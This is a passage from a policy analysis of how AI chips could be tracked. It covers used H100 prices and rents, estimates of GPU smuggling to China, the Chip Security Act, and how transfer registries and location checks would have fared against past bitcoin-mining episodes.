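Prices for the older A100 vary too widely for an average to be useful. Laurent (2026), in *Used AI GPU Prices 2026*, found refurbished 40-gigabyte cards at about $7,800 from specialised dealers, while a Reddit commenter put eBay prices at $2,000 to $4,000. These are mostly asking prices, and the cards differ in condition.

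Rents are better documented, and they surprised many people. At the end of 2025, Princeton CITP took low H100 rents as evidence against a strong resale market. Rents had fallen from over $8 an hour to about $2, and CITP expected H100s to become uneconomic once Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips were common. Instead, rents rose. SemiAnalysis attributes this to growing use of AI agents and to expensive memory, which made companies delay new servers. In September, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported that rents had risen 22% in a month, as customers who couldn't get newer chips rented H100s.

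| Date | H100 rent per hour | Type of price |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract, SemiAnalysis |
| December 2025 | $2.10 | Silicon Data index, quoted by Princeton CITP |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract, SemiAnalysis |
| August 2026 | $2.69 | Ornn index, quoted by 정 |
| September 2026 | $3.28 | Ornn index, quoted by 정 |

The rows come from different indexes, so only the changes within SemiAnalysis' and Ornn's figures are reliable.

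The dispute matters to investors because companies spread a chip's cost over its expected life. The investor Michael Burry, who bets on shares falling, argued in 2025 that large technology companies assume too long a life and so overstate their profits. Princeton CITP also doubts the usual assumption of five or six years, because a chip may be competitive for the most demanding work for only one or two. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says its chips are durable and in demand from renters. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that freely downloadable models extend the life of older GPUs, because people can run these models cheaply on rented hardware.

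Rents in 2026 support Huang's position on useful life, at least during a shortage. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing two- or three-year-old H100 contracts at the original rate, some until 2028. But SemiAnalysis also arranges rentals and sells market data, and Ornn sells data too, so neither is a neutral observer.

High rents don't show that the resale market could absorb a large sale without a collapse in prices. They may even keep the market small, because an owner with a paying tenant has no reason to sell. Compute Exchange opened a marketplace for used GPUs in July 2026 and said it had received requests for hundreds to tens of thousands of chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). These were requests rather than completed sales, so Princeton CITP's concern about too few buyers in a glut is still untested.

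### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about a third of China's AI computing power. It excludes chips abroad that Chinese companies rent over the internet.

Epoch AI combined two estimates. The first started with the chips alleged in court documents and press investigations to have been diverted or gone missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this total to allow for false claims and for chips that never reached China, then increased it to include undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators had found about a quarter of all smuggled chips, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. This gave a middle figure of 530,000.

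The second estimate started with sellers in China, where selling these chips is legal. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It used a wider range for the number of vendors in 2025, then allowed for chips that don't pass through dealers. The resulting estimate was 700,000 chips.

The two results are close, but they aren't fully independent, because both draw on some of the same press reports and cases. The detection rate is also largely a guess, based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The first estimate would be eight times as high if investigators had found 10% of the smuggling as it would be if they had found 80%. Two earlier estimates, by the think tank CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk, overlap with Epoch AI's, but ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

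China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion gap is enough to buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the average price in the largest criminal case. Some of the gap could have innocent causes, because countries record trade differently and many servers contain no AI chips.

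Nanos and colleagues, who write for SemiAnalysis, give a higher total of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China, which would be about 720,000 chips if all were GB300s. Their figure is from December 2026, so it includes almost another year of smuggling. They also found that servers from Malaysia and Indonesia had an average declared value of $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for ordinary servers.

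In the largest criminal case, American prosecutors allege that several employees of the server maker Supermicro sold $2.5 billion of servers, containing about 80,000 chips by Epoch AI's count, to a company that lacked the capacity to use or even store them all. Brokers working with the employees then allegedly sent most of the servers on to China. According to the indictment, $510 million worth arrived there in April and May 2025. The allegations had not been proved in court when Epoch AI published its estimate. A much smaller case, involving the company Hao Global and 1,776 H100s, ended in a plea deal.

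### Speed, borders and records

**Speed.** Accelerators, like mining machines, can be shipped faster than their new owners can plug them in. If the Supermicro allegations are correct, smugglers moved $510 million of hardware to China in two months, compared with the $330 million that Sealion Cargo's customers flew out of South-East Asia in the week of the 2025 tariff rush. Large new sites are harder to find for accelerators than for mining machines. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* notes that miners can install ASICs quickly, while an AI campus can take years to build. The eBay evidence is much less useful for accelerators, because they mostly sell by the server or cluster and can change users through rental without a sale.

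**Borders.** After China's ban, bitcoin machines went to places with electricity and spare racks, and most owners had no reason to hide the destination. Smugglers send AI chips where the law forbids them to go, and the price gap pays for shell companies and several layers of brokers. Customs records have the same weakness for both kinds of hardware. Taiwan's export figures show the first country that receives a server, just as China's did for mining machines. China's import figures, which record where a server was made, show 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China, according to Nanos and colleagues.

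The first sale of an AI accelerator is usually better recorded than that of a graphics card, because Nvidia and the server makers know their large customers. Later owners are harder to trace, as they were with mining machines. Officials and exporters had no reliable way of knowing who held an exported chip, according to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024). Since January 2026, American licences for selling H200s to China have restricted resale and required sellers to document the users, but Tang and Tran consider these conditions hard to check once the chips have arrived (*A Changing Export Control Landscape*, 2026). Nvidia now requires foreign cloud companies to install a location tool, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 says covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

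Even a physical inspection may not show where chips will end up. CNAS describes a smuggler who set up a company in Malaysia, bought 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors. The smuggler then shipped the chips to China.

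## Would a register of transfers have kept track of the mining fleets?

A register updated at every sale would have missed most of China's mining exodus in 2021, because the machines moved without changing owners. It could have recorded the graphics card sales of 2022, but only if huge numbers of small sellers had filed reports. Location checks would have helped track the exodus, but they can't detect a sale if the machine stays in place. In early December 2026 the US Congress was close to requiring location or inventory checks for exported AI chips. No American rule requires owners to report every resale.

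### What the proposals would require

The essay in Asterisk compares its proposed registry, which would be updated at each sale, to existing registries for cars, company shares and nuclear material. According to the essay, the tracking is technically easy, but governments would have to provide the coordination and incentives.

Convergence Analysis, an AI policy research group, studied how the United States could set up such a register in a proposal written before the 2024 presidential election. Manufacturers would register high-end chips with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, and later owners would report transfers. Registration looked manageable because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market, so BIS would have to deal with only two or three companies.

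Transfer reports would be harder to get. American organisations already have to report transfers of some military goods, but Convergence Analysis found no precedent for making one foreign company report a sale to another. It suggested expanding the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. Companies that didn't report could then lose access to future chips. The group expected allies to object, and warned that BIS couldn't enforce the policy without more funding.

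A third proposal relies on an identifier set at the factory. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, nacicankaya explains that chip factories burn this identifier into each chip using tiny fuses that can be set only once. It typically encodes the production batch, the silicon disc the chip came from and the chip's position on that disc. An inspector can read the identifier through test pins on the circuit board. A smuggler could spoil it by blowing more fuses, but changing it to a chosen number would mean opening the chip and rebuilding part of its circuitry.

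An insider at the factory could still alter the list of identifiers. To make such changes detectable, nacicankaya wants TSMC to run each identifier through a hash function, hash the results together in pairs, and repeat until only one short string is left. TSMC would publish that string, which reveals no identifiers. Changing even one entry later would produce a different string, so auditors could detect the change. nacicankaya assumes that TSMC has kept a full list, and says that working out where the chips went is harder.

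Location checks take their evidence from the chip itself. In a ping-based check, a server in a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within one millisecond can't be more than about 100 kilometres away. A server in Singapore would wait at least 26 milliseconds for a reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away.

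Checking a chip's location by timing its replies would have removed the main weakness of the Cambridge map of bitcoin mining, which is that miners could hide their location with a VPN. A VPN adds delay, so it can't make a distant chip look close. To fake a nearby location, an owner would need a copy of the chip's secret key or a connection faster than the check allows for.

### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

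The Chip Security Act is the main American proposal for location checks. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026. The action log on wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* page lists a 42–0 vote, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote.

By July, the bill's supporters expected to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, backed the plan on 3 December. He was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congressional leaders were due to release the text within days, so the Act was close to passing but not yet law.

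The Act has become more flexible since its early versions. The August 2025 text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) required each covered chip to have a mechanism "that permits location verification". The committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), requires a way to verify whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern". The Commerce Department could choose location pings or accept periodic audits at the buyer's site. *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) also lists the option of having American companies certify that they still control all their chips.

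The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year to introduce the requirement and to write a rule that makes companies report when a check fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, or when there is evidence of tampering. The department would also be allowed to keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, wants that record to be compulsory.

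Even a compulsory record would not be a full registry. The Act covers chips that companies export, or transfer to or within a foreign country, so it would not cover a sale between two American companies. And the record would list the chips' users, who often don't own them.

The American restrictions that took effect on 19 November 2026 include a reporting duty closer to a transfer notice. Companies need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia and the four other countries covered, or to transfer them within those countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent company are exempt, but the company sending or transferring the chips must then report the transaction. A resale in Malaysia should therefore lead to a licence application or a report, while a resale in many other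 countries would not.

Nvidia now requires foreign cloud companies to install a location tool called Fleet Intelligence. Its records feed into BIS audits, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026). The tool estimates location from server data and signal delay (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. It also cites an estimate by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not a data centre in southern Malaysia from one in Singapore.

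### Testing the tools on five mining episodes

Nobody appears to have tested these tools on mining hardware, so the entries in the table are inferences from how each tool works and what happened in each episode. They show the most a tool could have detected if it had existed at the time and every owner had complied. "Owner" means the tool would have detected a change of owner, and "place" means it would have detected a change of place.

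| Episode | What changed | Registry updated at each sale | Factory record alone | Location checks | Site licences that list hardware | Lenders' records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics card sales, 2022 | Usually both | Owner | Neither | Place | Neither | Neither |
| Exodus from China, 2021 | Mostly place | Neither | Neither | Place | Place | Neither |
| Repossessions, 2022–23 | Owner, sometimes place | Owner | Neither | Place | Both | Both |
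| Tariff airlift, 2025 | Mostly place | Owner (first buyer) | Neither | Place | Both | Neither |
| Evictions for AI, 2026 | Place | Neither | Neither | Place | Place | Neither |

During the exodus, a registry of sales would have recorded only the machines that owners sold, such as Bit Digital's roughly 11,000. It would also miss American Bitcoin's move of about 17,000 machines out of Hut 8's site. The registry could record these moves if owners also had to report each new address, but they would then have to file more notices.

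Location checks would have missed cases where machines changed owner without moving, such as the repossession at Greenidge and American Bitcoin's "on-rack" purchase from Bitmain in August 2025.

An unplugged machine can't answer a ping. Somebody monitoring pings in 2021 couldn't have told whether a machine that stopped responding was in storage, on a ship or scrapped, or whether its owner had disabled the check.

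The factory record would not have shown any transfers, but it would have made other records more useful. When Kazakhstan confiscated mining equipment in 2022, for example, officials could have read the identifiers and asked the manufacturer who first bought each machine. The record would not have shown how many cards mined Ethereum, since it would have counted all the cards the manufacturers made, including those gamers bought.

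Site licences do well in the table because a site's operator has to account for every machine in the building, including customers' machines. But they would have missed the card sales, since many of the cards were in homes. During the exodus, they would have worked only where machines arrived at licensed sites, and many mines in Kazakhstan never registered.

Lenders had good records of the machines they financed, but there is no sign that loans covered much of the hardware in the other four episodes. When American Bitcoin bought machines in August 2025, it pledged bitcoin as collateral rather than the machines.

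### How many notices would a registry receive?

On the middle estimate of 14.6 million Ethereum mining cards, at most 8.6 million, or 59%, left mining on the day of the Merge. If their owners had sold all of them over the next 180 days, a registry would have received about 48,000 notices a day. Sales through dealers would have doubled this, because each card would have been sold twice. By comparison, Kazakhstan has registered 415,000 machines since 2023, a little over 300 a day.

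Accelerators would generate far fewer notices. The table counts each of the world's about 22 million H100-equivalents as one chip, which probably overstates the number of notices in two of the cases. It also assumes that staff would have to query one notice in ten and spend an hour on each query.

| Case | Chips sold | Period | Notices per day | Staff needed for queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cards that left mining at the Merge | 8.6 million | 180 days | 48,000 | 600 |
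| A tenth of the world's accelerators | 2.2 million | 1 year | 6,000 | 75 |
| A tenth of one large owner's accelerators | 300,000 | 180 days | 1,700 | 21 |

If sellers filed one notice for each server of eight chips, the second case would fall to about 750 notices a day and the third to about 210. The staffing figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that the number of notices isn't a serious obstacle for accelerators. The number would have been a serious obstacle for graphics cards, especially since the notices would have come from people who had never dealt with the registry.

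### How quickly would the record go wrong?

Even if a registry records every notice it receives, it will miss sales that nobody reports. Suppose each sale has the same chance, *p*, of being reported, independent of earlier sales. The chance that a chip's history is complete after *n* sales is then *p*ⁿ.

| Chance that a seller reports | Complete after 1 sale | After 3 sales | After 5 sales |
|---|---|---|---|
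| 99% | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 59% |
| 70% | 70% | 34% | 17% |
| 30% | 30% | 3% | 0.2% |

The bottom row uses the share of Russian miners who had registered by mid-2025, according to the country's deputy finance minister. The figure shows how low compliance can be when a reporting system is new, although registering as a miner is different from reporting a sale.

A register would show a chip's current owner more reliably than its full history, because the current owner's name depends only on the latest sale being reported. This assumes that the registry accepts a notice from a seller it doesn't have on file. If 90% of sales were reported, the register would list the right owner for nine chips in ten, even after five sales. A government that only wants to know who has a chip today could therefore tolerate some gaps in the history.

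Asking both the buyer and the seller to report each sale would make the register much more complete. If each reports 90% of the time, independently of the other, only 1% of sales would go unreported. The chance of a complete history after three sales would rise from 73% to 97%.

These formulas describe forgetfulness better than smuggling. A smuggler and a willing buyer would both choose not to report their sale, which is the kind the government most wants to know about. Honest mistakes also make smuggling harder to detect. If a large owner sold 300,000 chips and 10% of the notices went missing, the registry would list 30,000 chips under the wrong owner, and officials would have to investigate them to find any that had gone abroad illegally.

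### Who would report, and who would pay?

Small sellers would have been the hardest for a register to track. Somebody who sold three graphics cards for cash in 2022 would have gained nothing by filing a notice and had little chance of being caught for not filing. eBay could have filed notices for its sellers, but it handled less than 1% of the cards that left mining.

Accelerators have far fewer owners than mining machines, and the five largest owners already have staff who keep lists of their equipment and could do the reporting. But smugglers are more likely to be among the smaller owners, who together have the equivalent of more than 6 million H100s.

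Another objection is that honest owners would pay for a system that smugglers ignore. Governments could reduce this cost by placing more of the duty on manufacturers, lenders and large sites, which already need records for their own business. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence free of charge. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Nvidia also requires cloud companies to hand over customer lists before it allocates chips to them.

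Nvidia can insist on this because its customers want more chips. It has less power over someone who buys used chips from them and doesn't expect to deal with Nvidia. Nvidia also makes its money by selling chips, and until recently it opposed tighter export controls, so a government that relied on its records would need to check them.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, says that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't comment on Foster's account. Its decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory makes the association's doubts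 less convincing, though the tool has not yet been tested against large numbers of users trying to deceive it.

### Would tracking expose owners or drive trade underground?

A list of where the most powerful chips are would help spies and saboteurs as well as export officials. Companies may also want to keep the size of their fleets secret from competitors. Riot raised a similar concern when it sued over the American survey of cryptocurrency mines.

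The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says ping-based checks protect privacy and don't allow government surveillance. This is plausible for a simple ping, which shows only roughly how far away the chip is. Audits and a central record of users would reveal much more. Unlike the Cambridge centre, a registry can't protect privacy by collecting only country totals, but officials could keep exact addresses in a separate database that few people can open.

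Tighter controls may also lead traders to hide their sales, as China's ban appears to have led some miners to hide their operations. If registered chips are harder to sell to restricted buyers, unregistered ones will be worth more.

The CAIS Action Fund argues that without location checks, BIS must either restrict exports broadly, which drives foreign buyers towards Chinese chips, or approve more exports and accept more smuggling. With reliable checks, BIS could approve more sales to honest buyers. That might shrink the illegal market in countries where buyers currently struggle to get licences, but it would do little about demand in China, where the best chips would still be banned.

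### Which designs does the mining record support?

The strongest case is for a system that records both sales and moves. Machines moved without being sold during the exodus and the evictions, while some repossessions involved a sale but no move. Combining transfer notices with location checks could cover both, and investigators could start with any mismatch between the two.

Large sites are good places to collect reports. An AI data centre and its tenants could each report the same chips, so officials could compare the two accounts, as Russia's tax service can for mining machines. The American rule on remote access already focuses on large suppliers. It applies to data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance, according to Faisal's article on customer lists. That equals about 760 H100s.

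Sellers would have to report transfers quickly. If they had 30 days, chips that travelled as fast as the mining machines in the 2025 airlift could reach another country about three weeks before the notice was due. Requiring notice before shipment would solve this, but it could delay honest buyers with deadlines.

Inspections should come without warning. Rehman points out that the Act's "periodic" audits could follow a predictable schedule, which would give owners time to move or replace chips. Checking only once is also risky, as shown by the smuggler who sent 2,400 chips to China after an inspection in Malaysia.

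The MineOne case is a reason to ask who controls a chip's owner, because a registry full of unfamiliar company names could have the same weakness as Wyoming's land records.

The history of mining doesn't show whether the threat of losing future chips would make foreign owners report, because no mining register had a comparable penalty. It also doesn't show how well signed identifiers or pings would work against a government willing to spend heavily on defeating them, since miners who wanted to hide could use a VPN. And it offers little evidence about rental. A Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia without changing the chip's owner or location, so even a perfect record of transfers would not include the rental.
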